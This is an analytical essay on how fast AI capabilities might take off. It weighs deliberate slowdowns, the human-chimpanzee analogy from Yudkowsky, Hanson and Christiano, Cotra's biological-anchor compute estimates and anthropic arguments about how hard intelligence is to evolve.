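Most forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that nobody chooses to slow it down. Davidson expects less than a year between AI that matches professionals at all cognitive tasks and superintelligence, unless humanity decides to slow down, which he thinks it should. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 also assumes no substantial slowdown. A reader who puts the chance at 50% without a slowdown, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce it to 10%, should forecast 38% overall.

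The effect of a slowdown depends on which term it restricts. In the illustration at the start of this section, freezing both chips and spending would lengthen takeoff from 3.5 years to eight. If AI had already tripled software progress, the same freeze would lengthen it only from 1.9 years to 2.7. Limits on compute are therefore much more effective before the software loop becomes strong. A late freeze would probably have more effect than calculated here, however, because it would also leave fewer chips for experiments. Pausing the training of new models while chip production continues would build up an overhang of unused computing power for whoever resumes first.

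Altman and Brockman's proposal of November 2026 would instead have developers show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits, perhaps measured by perplexity. Suppose there is a limit at every tenfold increase in effective compute, each safety check takes six months, and developers keep buying chips and improving their software during the checks. If effective compute grows by 1.15 orders of magnitude a year, a developer takes about ten months to get from one limit to the next, so the checks don't lengthen the takeoff. At five orders of magnitude a year, they would stretch a takeoff of about ten months to about twenty. The limits would therefore delay a very fast takeoff much more than a slow one. The delays would be longer in either case if developers needed each new model to help build the next, and progress could stop altogether if nobody managed to show that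 the safeguards worked.

Rivals that don't take part are the greatest obstacle to a deliberate slowdown. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes restraint unstable. If one country doubled its physical output every year and another limited itself to doubling every ten years, the first would pull ahead by a factor of about 23 in five years. Restraint would then need an agreement that each side could check. Counting chips and gigawatt data centres is much easier than monitoring research on algorithms, which is a reason to reach such an agreement while takeoff still depends on building more chips and data centres.

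## The argument from apes to humans

An older argument for a sudden takeoff is based on evolution, which has already produced human-level intelligence once, rather than on growth rates for software, chips and spending. Humans and chimpanzees share ancestors who lived only a few million years ago, yet humans have since walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees live in shrinking patches of forest. By analogy, AI might leave us behind just as abruptly.

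This human-chimpanzee argument comes mainly from Yudkowsky. In his *Surprised by Brains* (2008), a believer and a sceptic watch early hominids, the ancestors and extinct relatives of modern humans, and argue about whether brains will ever matter much. The sceptic says that hominids share 95% of their genome with chimpanzees, so if hominids become good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95% as good. This forecast was reasonable but turned out to be completely wrong. The believer can only guess at the flaw in the reasoning. Perhaps learning compounds during childhood, or perhaps a single missing component makes a very large difference in ability.

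*Hard takeoff* applies the lesson to AI, but only says that the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" a critical threshold in general intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks more closely at how much ability natural selection produced for a given amount of selection. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards.
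2. Hominid brains have changed only modestly since then.
3. Humans became vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
4. The changes to the brain explain the gain in power.
5. Building AI is similar enough to the evolution of the brain that small changes in design could have equally large effects.
6. So AI capability may jump.

Nobody disputes that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees, but the other premises need checking.

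### How much the brain changed

A few million years is short for evolution, but it is long enough for many genetic changes to build on one another. At 25 years per generation, five million years is 200,000 generations. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene giving its carriers a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations, or 22,000 years, to spread through a population of 500,000. Many useful genes can spread at once, but a gene that helps only in combination with another can't spread this way until the other is common. Even if the genes spread one at a time, there was time for about 230 of them. *Hard takeoff* accordingly allows that the gap between apes and humans may come from a long cascade of changes rather than from one final part.

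Hominid brains grew gradually. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzees'. If the common ancestor's brain was about as big as a chimpanzee's, hominid brains grew by an average of about 3% every 100,000 years. Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy* gives the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that brains grew by a tablespoonful every 100,000 years between two million and 250,000 years ago. This is less than a grain of rice per generation, and about a fifth of a modern brain over the whole period.

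The human brain also has much the same layout as a chimpanzee's, though it has about 86 billion neurons, compared with the chimpanzee's 28 billion. Yudkowsky describes it as a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex and no doubt many small adjustments. Hanson similarly says, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that researchers who study human uniqueness attribute language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain, with no clear difference in architecture.

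Hanson and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from this. Yudkowsky sees the enormous effects of modest changes as a sign that intelligence has thresholds. Hanson doubts that AI will depend on one big innovation, and the lack of a new brain architecture in humans fits that view. He says evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would influence him.

The changes may have been larger than they look, because brain scans and skulls don't show algorithms. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours and elephants have more neurons. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference is algorithmic. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a brain four times as large were enough, evolution would probably have produced humans much sooner.

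Yudkowsky also argues that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable to hominids. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere, perhaps on its immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. The argument seems right, but as Yudkowsky admits, it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

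He finds no sign of sharply diminishing returns either. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger, which could hide some decline in returns. But returns can't have fallen very far, because natural selection barely works on small advantages. A gene with a 0.3% advantage takes ten times as long to spread as one with a 3% advantage, and is a tenth as likely to spread at all.

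These points describe steady progress, so they support a different argument from the one about a jump. Natural selection improved brains from outside, slowly and without foresight, and still produced steady or slightly rising returns. A mind that could direct its own improvement should therefore improve at an accelerating rate. This argument doesn't require a missing component that causes a jump when added, but it does require a strong feedback loop. Recent measurements of AI research are much more direct evidence about that loop than fossils are.

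### When humans became powerful

Human power did grow suddenly, but long after the brain had reached roughly its modern size. Wilson's period of brain growth ends 250,000 years ago, and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people have spent about 95% of the time since then as hunter-gatherers. The table compares the growth of brains with the growth of population. It assumes five million people at the start of farming (a rough guess), one billion in 1800 and eight billion today.

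| Measure | Growth | Period | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | 4-fold | 5 million years | 2.5 million years |
| Population since the start of farming | 1,600-fold | 12,000 years | 1,100 years |
| Population since 1800 | 8-fold | 225 years | 75 years |

Technology followed a similar pattern. Hominids made much the same stone handaxes for more than a million years while their brains grew, and most of what separates human technology from a chimpanzee's tools appeared after that growth ended. Whether human evolution contains a jump depends on what one plots, as it does with LEDs, which jumped ahead of their own trend but not the trend for lighting as a whole.

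In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) makes this delay the main objection to the analogy. The leap has unfolded gradually since the first humans appeared, rather than soon after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and it has accelerated in recent centuries. It owes as much to cultural evolution as to biological evolution. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics about as well as we can, but they had nobody to teach them.

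Yudkowsky could reply that the last important change to the brain came late and did not affect its size. *Hard takeoff* mentions the sudden improvement in artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago, which might fit such a change. Changes to the brain made human power possible, but even a late change would not explain why farming, writing and industry came so much later, or why they spread among people whose brains were already alike.

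### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano agrees that humans pulled far ahead of chimpanzees, but explains it by a change in what evolution was selecting for. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that chimpanzees' survival depends very little on making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so there could be simple changes that would make them much better at all three. Evolution doesn't select for skills because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains enormously. Once circumstances changed so that these skills helped individuals survive and reproduce, the skills could improve very quickly.

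Christiano doesn't expect AI to improve suddenly in the way a trait can when breeders first select for it, because AI developers select for usefulness all along. For example, a farmer who has bred sheep only for wool may find that their milk yield has hardly changed in decades. If the farmer starts breeding for milk, the yield rises sharply, and someone who saw only a graph of the yield might look for a breakthrough in sheep biology to explain the rise.

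*Hard takeoff* also raises the possibility that the decisive change made hominids more curious, so that they used their existing brainpower in new ways. In that case, we should not expect a matching jump in AI. But Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) gives an explanation that doesn't need any change in selection, which is that each improvement may have opened the way to the next. For example, modelling other minds may have led to modelling one's own, which supported language, which created politics and rewarded cleverness. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know the actual order of events, and concedes that this is a sample of one.

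*Continuing the takeoffs debate* questions both halves of Christiano's argument. If a simple change could have given chimpanzees useful culture, it is odd that such culture never started among close relatives, as other kinds of cooperation did. The post gives a 50% chance that such simple changes exist for chimpanzees or other animals, and only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI. Researchers have missed such changes before, for example when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*.

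Developers also can't select for usefulness directly. They train AI on a measurable target and hope that useful abilities follow. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-3 to predict text, and it gained useful abilities as a result. If developers choose the wrong target, AI could lack an important ability for years and then gain it quickly when they change the target.

The reasoning models of 2024 came from a change in what developers select for, which shows that such changes can speed up progress. But the first of those models was at most about two years ahead of the earlier trend, a far smaller gap than the one between humans and chimpanzees.

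A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* defends Christiano on the grounds that what a process selects for matters more than how skillfully it selects. Even if developers had no more foresight than evolution, their AI would improve continuously as long as they kept judging it by its usefulness. An AI that does half of a job well is also worth paying for, because people can do the rest, whereas an animal must be good enough at everything to survive. This is a good reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow more smoothly than hominid power did, except in work where an incomplete ability is worth almost nothing.

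### Culture as a threshold

The delay in the table makes more sense if human power came from cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up across generations as people learn from each other. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a feedback loop in which more know-how favoured bigger brains and better learners, who then built up more know-how. This loop would also explain why general reasoning and culture seem to have developed together.

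Small changes in learning could have had large effects on such a loop. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites experiments by Lewis and Laland on how accurately learners copy skills. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of learners lasts ten people on average. At 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A steadily improving brain could therefore produce sudden growth in what a species knows.

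*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes a sharper threshold. A piece of culture survives only if each person who knows it passes it on to more than one other person on average. If 100 people know a technique and each passes it on to an average of 0.95 people in the next generation, about 8 people know it after 50 generations. With an average of 1.05, about 1,150 do. According to the post, crossing this threshold started a second great evolutionary search, which runs on many brains at once and continues after they die.

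AI might cross a similar threshold. Yudkowsky imagines people who could transfer whole skills to each other perfectly, and thousands of copies of Einstein who shared their thoughts. AIs might be able to share knowledge in these ways. By that standard, humans have barely begun to share knowledge. If 10,000 copies of a model each worked for a week and pooled everything they learned, each copy would gain about 190 years of experience, minus any overlap in what they learned.

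On another reading, culture was a one-off gain that AI already has. Language models train on a large part of what people have written, so they don't have to rediscover farming or calculus. This body of knowledge also grows more slowly than AI improves, at least until AI writes much of it. Language gave early humans access to each other's discoveries, but today's AI has no untapped store of written knowledge on the same scale.

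Yudkowsky discusses this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He accepts that hominids may have crossed one or more thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical" that all the big ones lie in our past. He notes that every gain happens only once in some sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains keep coming. The Industrial Revolution came after printing, which he takes as evidence that language had not already provided most of the benefit of sharing knowledge. He also suspects that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

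The chimpanzee example makes it hard to say how much of human power comes from brains and how much from culture. If that power is roughly the product of the two, neither contributes a separate share, just as no separate share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. AI has already absorbed much of what people wrote down. Whether it can keep adding to that knowledge without people is nearly the same question as whether the software loop can sustain itself, and we can't answer it from human prehistory.

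### Why chimpanzees could not copy us

In a comment on *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson gives another reason why chimpanzees fell so far behind. Useful genes rarely cross between species, so once early humans had evolved important brain improvements, these could spread only as humans themselves spread. But ideas did spread between human groups, so Hanson asks what would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs.

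Yudkowsky replied that people could not install an improved cortical algorithm in their own heads, even if AIs traded such algorithms freely. Hanson answered that he had asked about other AIs. Each was right, but Yudkowsky was talking about the gap between AIs and people, and Hanson about the gap between one AI and the others. People can't copy an AI's improvements into their brains, so AI could leave humans behind as humans left chimpanzees behind. But developers can copy each other's methods, and lately they have caught up with each new leader within months. AI could therefore pull far ahead of people without any one project pulling far ahead of the rest. How much rivals can copy will depend on how well developers keep their methods secret.

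### The 2021 exchange

Chimpanzees came up again in a discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), where Yudkowsky objected that a design with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the impact. He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of humans' effect on the environment. He argued that evolution selected our ancestors for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting each other, yet the resulting brains could also build nuclear reactors. Since relatively few genes separate us from chimpanzees, he concluded that some small additions to a mind must bring ability in many fields at once.

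Yudkowsky thinks it doesn't matter that evolution was not looking for such an addition. He argues that Christiano showed only that AI might develop differently, and then treated smooth progress as the default. This is a fair criticism of any confident forecast of smooth progress, but it doesn't show that developers will find the same kind of addition, or that they will find it before less general AI has changed the world.

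Christiano replied that cultural evolution should have overtaken biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, not when culture suddenly became infinitely fast. Similarly, he argued, AI should overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do. At that point, he expected AI's impact to double in about a year rather than in weeks. Yudkowsky asked when exactly hominid intelligence had been as fast as evolution, and what one would put on the vertical axis of a graph comparing them.

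The crossover argument is sound if the faster process starts small and grows, but the crossover can still look sudden on a long timescale. Suppose culture's contribution doubled every 1,000 years while evolution's stayed constant. Culture would take about 6,600 years to go from a tenth of evolution's contribution to ten times as much. That is hundreds of human generations, but only about 0.1% of a graph covering five million years. If AI's contribution to research doubled every five months while people's stayed constant, the same change would take almost three years, which may or may not count as a jump depending on who needs to respond to it.

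The two also discussed Codex, OpenAI's early coding model. Christiano thought it was still not useful, and expected "crappy coding assistants" to become gradually less crappy and to speed up coding a great deal before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky expected various jumps in its ability over the years. Coding has gone much more as Christiano expected. AI came to write nearly all of Anthropic's new code only after years in which weaker assistants did part of the work. Hominid evolution had no similar stage in which apes were slightly useful as engineers, so AI already differs from it in this respect. But Yudkowsky had said his more confident predictions were about a later stage, and these are still untested.

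### Is evolution the right counterpart of training?

Some critics reject the comparison between brain evolution and AI development altogether. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues against one version of it. In this version, evolution slowly built brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could improve them, and training might likewise create something inside a model that gains abilities far faster than training can add them. People who expect this call it a sharp left turn.

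Pope objects that human progress took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI training. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Suppose each animal learns 100 useful facts in its life, while evolution adds one fact's worth of instinct every 1,000 generations. Without teaching, the species gains only one fact in 1,000 generations. If each generation passes on one new fact to all its descendants, the species gains another 1,000 facts in the same period, although no individual learns any faster.

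AI training, by contrast, keeps its results. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each adjustment builds on the last. If Pope's objection is right, we should compare training with an animal's learning during its life rather than with evolution. The table shows how this changes the analogy.

| In human history | If training is like evolution | If training is like learning during a life |
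|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers trying out designs |
| Genes | Model weights | Architecture and training code |
| Learning during a life | What a model works out while in use | Gradient descent |
| Culture | Something AI has yet to develop | Training on human text |

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related distinction between an outer algorithm, which searches for a way of learning, and an inner algorithm, which does the learning. Evolution was the outer algorithm that found human intelligence. Byrnes expects people to write AI's inner algorithm themselves, as they write other learning programs, rather than find it by blind search. If he is right, the pace of hominid evolution would be a poor guide to the pace of AI. But a researcher could still suddenly think of a much better learning algorithm, so this objection doesn't rule out a jump.

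*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's history. It argues that our ancestors probably already passed on as much of what they learned as was worth the effort, and that other apes also have some traditions. Something must have made passing on knowledge more valuable, and the start of cultural evolution is one candidate. If so, humans gained a new process of discovery as well as a better way to retain knowledge, and AI might one day start another such process.

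AI also doesn't keep everything it learns. When a model works out how to repair an unfamiliar program, its weights usually stay the same, and the discovery is lost unless the model writes it down or developers train on it later. A reliable way to keep and combine what millions of copies learn at work would be fairly close to what Pope thinks happened to humans. Pope's objection is therefore convincing against the idea that ordinary training must repeat the human takeoff, but it doesn't rule out a similar change.

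### Which premises survive

The claims about timing and brain anatomy hold, though nobody can read a brain's algorithms from its size or layout. The claim that changes to the brain explain human power holds only in part, because those changes needed culture and hundreds of thousands of years to have their full effect. The weakest premise is that building AI is similar enough to the evolution of the brain for the argument to apply to AI. Developers test for usefulness, train on human text and keep most of what training achieves, all advantages that chimpanzees' ancestors lacked.

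Without that premise, the human case still shows that a fairly small difference between two minds can have enormous effects once other conditions are in place. That is a good reason not to assume that AI with nearly all the parts of a more powerful system will have nearly all of its effects. But we can't infer from one species' history how likely AI developers are to come across such a difference, or how large the resulting jump would be.

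## What brains and evolution suggest about the computation needed

Forecasters have also estimated how much computation a brain does and how much computation evolution needed to produce one. These estimates are more informative about when powerful AI will become affordable, and how hard it is to find, than about how quickly takeoff will go.

### The ladder of brains

Christiano suggested comparing AI with what evolution achieved at each brain size. By his rough account, each tenfold increase in computation brings a visible improvement in ability, from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans. Ranking animals by neuron count gives a similar order.

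| Animal | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Ant | 250,000 |
| Honeybee | 1 million |
| Frog | 16 million |
| Pigeon | 310 million |
| Dog | 2.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion |
| Human | 86 billion |
| African elephant | 250 billion |

If AI follows the same pattern, its abilities should keep improving visibly as developers scale it up. But elephants have about three times as many neurons as humans. Counting only the neurons in the cortex, or the connections between neurons, might rank humans first. But if we choose a count because it gives the ranking we expected, that ranking is no longer evidence that size produces intelligence.

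It is also hard to tell what an AI could do with as much computation as a given animal's brain. Animals show the abilities that are useful in their habitats, and an AI that could control a dog's body as well as a dog's brain does might be superhuman at other things. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated that the AI of 2020 should have been only somewhat more capable than a bee and much less capable than a mouse, but GPT-3, released that year, could write fluent English. Brain size may indicate something about general ability, but it is a poor guide to which tasks AI will master first.

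### The step from chimpanzee to human, measured in compute

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it triples in about nine months. But a larger model also needs more training data. The *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that data should grow in proportion to model size, so tripling the size triples both the number of examples and the computation for each one. Training compute then has to grow ninefold, which takes about eighteen months.

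Ordinary AI progress therefore takes a year or two to produce a difference in scale that took evolution millions of years. This doesn't show how much more capable the larger model would be. At that rate, developers have increased scale by this much about four times since GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, and none of those increases produced a gap in ability as wide as the one between humans and chimpanzees. The calculation also doesn't show whether ability would rise smoothly over the eighteen months or mostly in the last few weeks.

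Davidson guesses that better algorithms in the human brain add another factor of three, for a total of about ten. Matching that would take 10 to 100 times the effective compute, depending on whether training data grows too. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, that increase takes 11 to 21 months. He also considers rats, which might manage 20% of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it. That comparison gives a gap of four to six orders of magnitude, which would take roughly three and a half to five years to close at the same growth rate.

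Differences among people suggest a smaller gap. Davidson estimates from several studies that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 110. But this extrapolates far beyond any difference between real human brains. All of these comparisons also ignore how uneven AI's abilities are. As Davidson notes, calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. The gap between the first useful AI and AI that can do everything is probably larger than the brain comparisons suggest.

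### Biological anchors

Cotra's report uses brains and evolution to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It gives six estimates, called anchors, which all assume 2020 algorithms.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does on the way to its most productive age. Cotra assumes 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

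10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra doesn't expect AI to learn this efficiently. GPT-3 trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies also start with abilities that evolution gave them. She therefore raised the median to 10^27 FLOP, and then to 10^28 because companies would probably have built transformative AI already if the smallest training runs were enough.

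The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all nervous systems since the first ones appeared. Most of the animals were tiny, so Cotra treats a nematode worm as typical:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The evolution anchor is surely much too high as an estimate of the computation engineers need. By the same reckoning, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than a second of evolution, so it should have been no smarter than a primitive jellyfish. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, and thought there was about another 10% chance that AI would need even more computation.

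*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the very different totals that critics have proposed. Some critics object that evolution also needed an environment, and that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Another estimate, based on the sunlight reaching the Earth, is 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt lower this to 2 × 10^40 FLOP by assuming that living things turn energy into computation about as efficiently as a human body does. They also distinguish the computation evolution used from the computation people would need to imitate it. The molecular figure matters only if AI has to develop in a perfect copy of nature, and today's models have learned a great deal from text.

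Cotra relied most on three anchors that start from a neural network somewhat more powerful than the brain. They differ in how long the model must work before feedback shows whether a change has helped. Suppose a model does 10^16 FLOP per second and needs 3 × 10^14 attempts to learn. If each attempt lasts one second, training takes 3 × 10^30 FLOP. If each lasts a year, it takes about 10^38. For the remaining anchor, based on the genome, Cotra also assumed long attempts but gave the model only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

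We can only roughly compare these figures with the largest training runs of 2026, because developers have published little about them. The largest run of mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 4.5-fold growth a year, the largest runs now use around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, which equals a few minutes of evolution by Cotra's figures. If software efficiency has also tripled each year since 2020, a run of that size does as much as about 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP would have done with 2020 algorithms. The last column assumes that both rates continue.

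| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after Cotra's adjustments | 10^28 | Already passed |
| Neural network, short attempts | 10^31 | 0.7 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2.9 |
| Neural network, medium attempts | 3 × 10^34 | 3.8 |
| Neural network, long attempts | 10^38 | 6.9 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 9.6 |

Spending is unlikely to keep growing this fast for that long, so the later dates are probably too early. Even so, fast growth reduces how much the choice of anchor affects the dates. The short and long neural-network anchors differ by a factor of ten million, but at current growth rates their dates are only about six years apart.

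### Why the anchors say little about speed

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method is useful for ruling out extreme forecasts. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on very long tasks, and the method leaves out obstacles such as finding suitable training data. But under Cotra's projections, by 2060 developers could afford almost any training run they might need. Karnofsky therefore gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 and a two-in-three chance by 2100, and said he would struggle to understand a forecast far outside that range.

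A bound of this kind applies to one level of AI capability, but takeoff speed depends on the gap in compute between two levels. Suppose transformative AI needs 10^34 FLOP. If AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks needs 10^30, going from one to the other takes about three and a half years at 13.5-fold annual growth. If the weaker AI needs 3 × 10^33, it takes about five months. Davidson therefore had to add an estimate of the effective FLOP gap to turn Cotra's method into a takeoff forecast.

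The anchors do limit how large that gap can be, since a low requirement leaves little room between today's AI and the end of the process. But Cotra also used a view about takeoff speed to choose between anchors. One of her objections to the lifetime anchor was that it implied the world would jump from 3% growth to 30% with nothing in between, whereas technology usually progresses more smoothly. Someone who cites the resulting forecast as evidence for gradual takeoff is therefore partly assuming the conclusion.

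### How the method has held up

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was nearer 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

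As a result, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growing by ten orders of magnitude takes 18 years at the first rate and under 10 at the second. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model in 2025, the model's forecast for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* replies that estimating the computation AGI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong. Alexander would answer that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast hardly changes if we keep only the anchor that assumes a brain-sized network and attempts lasting hours or days. That makes the forecast less sensitive to the extreme anchors, but it doesn't confirm the middle one. Nobody has yet trained AGI, so the growth rates are the only properly tested part of the model.

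Alexander also considers the short-attempt anchor ruled out because AI has mastered tasks that take people seconds, but this may be premature. By the estimate behind the table, the largest training runs are still about seven times too small to reach that anchor. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year, however, they have already passed it.

### Observers only see evolution succeed

The evolution anchor assumes that running evolution once would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* why we can't take this for granted. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, anyone who wonders about it will find that it evolved on their own planet. We therefore seem unable to infer from our own existence how lucky evolution had to be. If evolution produces intelligence on one such planet in a million, someone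 rerunning it should expect to need a million Earths, or 10^47 FLOP. This is the top of the range that Ahuja and Schmidt report for such corrections.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on one in ten living planets or on one in a million. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Every evolved observer lives where evolution succeeded, whichever hypothesis is true, so the odds stay even. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be 100,000 times as many observers under the first hypothesis, so it becomes 100,000 times as likely as the second.

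Self-indication thus makes it almost impossible to believe that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, even with very strong evidence that it is. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to settling a question about biology this way. Self-indication doesn't favour theVIEW that intelligence evolves as easily as possible either, since we appeared late in our planet's life and see no sign of aliens.

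Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the useful evidence comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Our own ancestors must have taken every step needed for human intelligence, or we wouldn't be here to observe it, but other animals didn't have to. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived more than 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities separately. A crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So complex learning probably isn't very hard to evolve from a primitive nervous system.

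Human intelligence could still have depended on luck in several ways. Nervous systems evolved only once among these animals' ancestors, and their wormlike common ancestor may have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible. The way an octopus or a crow thinks may also not scale up to human thinking. No other living species has reached human level, though humans could have prevented this by taking over the niche first.

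The timing of evolution also suggests that it probably didn't have to pass hundreds of hard steps, meaning steps that would usually take much longer than the time available. Suppose people have one hour to pick a series of locks, and we hear only from those who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that usually takes ten hours will have taken about as long as one that usually takes a million years, and the time left at the end will be similar. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left out of more than five billion. If evolution had to pass seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely, although a few steps could each have been extremely improbable.

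Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. This is evidence against recent brain evolution having required a long series of improbable events. It is weaker evidence against a single such event, because observers would appear soon after the final hard step, whenever it occurred.

AI now provides evidence without this problem. People would have existed to observe the result whether or not language models learned to prove difficult theorems, so the models' success suggests that intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to find. That success also took far less computation than the evolution anchor.

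### What machines can do that brains can't

Even if AI needed as much computation to learn as a brain does, it wouldn't share a brain's other limits. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman notes that software is easy to copy and edit, and runs faster on faster hardware. Current models use some of these advantages much more than others.

AI companies already make full use of copying. Each child has to learn to read, but a company trains a model once and runs as many copies as its chips allow. Davidson adds that AI workers need no sleep or retirement, and that a person uses the same brain for everything while companies can give easy tasks to smaller models, which they already do.

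Brain size is also limited, since a brain has to fit inside a skull. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, close to Cotra's estimate for a human brain, so the largest known data centre has the raw computing power of roughly 1.5 million brains. Developers use this computing power mostly to train models and run many copies of them, and much less to run a single enormous mind.

Electronic signals travel more than a million times as fast as nerve impulses, but AI usually finishes tasks only several times faster than people. This is because a language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each takes a full pass through the network. Faster chips and shorter chains of reasoning could therefore speed up AI research even if models got no smarter.

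Developers have only begun to take advantage of their ability to edit an AI's design. They can save a model, retrain it and return to the old version if the change fails. AI also now writes much of the code for its successors. But nobody understands a model's weights well enough to change most skills by editing the weights directly, so changes usually require more training and can have unexpected effects.

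## How much weight evolutionary analogies deserve

Only some comparisons between evolution and AI bear directly on takeoff speed. The 2021 forum post sorted the comparisons into three levels. The first two, taken from Byrnes, are the outer algorithm that searches for a mind and the inner algorithm that does the thinking. The post added a third, the mind's effects on the world. The table gives seven of the post's fourteen comparisons. The last column gives the author's confidence, out of five, in judging evolution and AI development alike or different in that respect.

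| Comparison | Level | Alike or different | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a blind search found intelligence, so it can't be very hard to find | Search | Alike | 4 |
| Selection pressures changed during evolution, but developers always want useful AI | Search | Different | 4 |
| Larger brains and larger models are more capable | Mind | Alike | 4 |
| Language came late in evolution and early in AI | Mind | Different | 1 |
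| Humans rose quickly over their relatives | Effects | Alike | 4 |
| Shared knowledge can make progress jump | Search and effects | Alike | 3 |
| AI is easy to copy, enlarge and improve | Search and mind | Different | 5 |

Only comparisons of effects are directly about speed. Estimates of how hard intelligence is to find, or how much computation a mind needs, give a speed only when combined with growth rates, which have to come from AI. Comparing effects doesn't require growth rates, but it assumes that everything behind the effects is similar enough. The author thought effects mattered most for decisions, but that a similarity between two kinds of mind was far from enough to show that their effects would match.

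The author considered evolution a reasonable analogy but wanted much more evidence before treating it as rigorous support for a forecast. They trusted it more to show that something could happen than to provide a number. They did not decide how much weight it deserves relative to economic arguments, and thought the answer depended largely on how seriously one takes the differences between evolution and AI development, especially AI's ability to improve itself.

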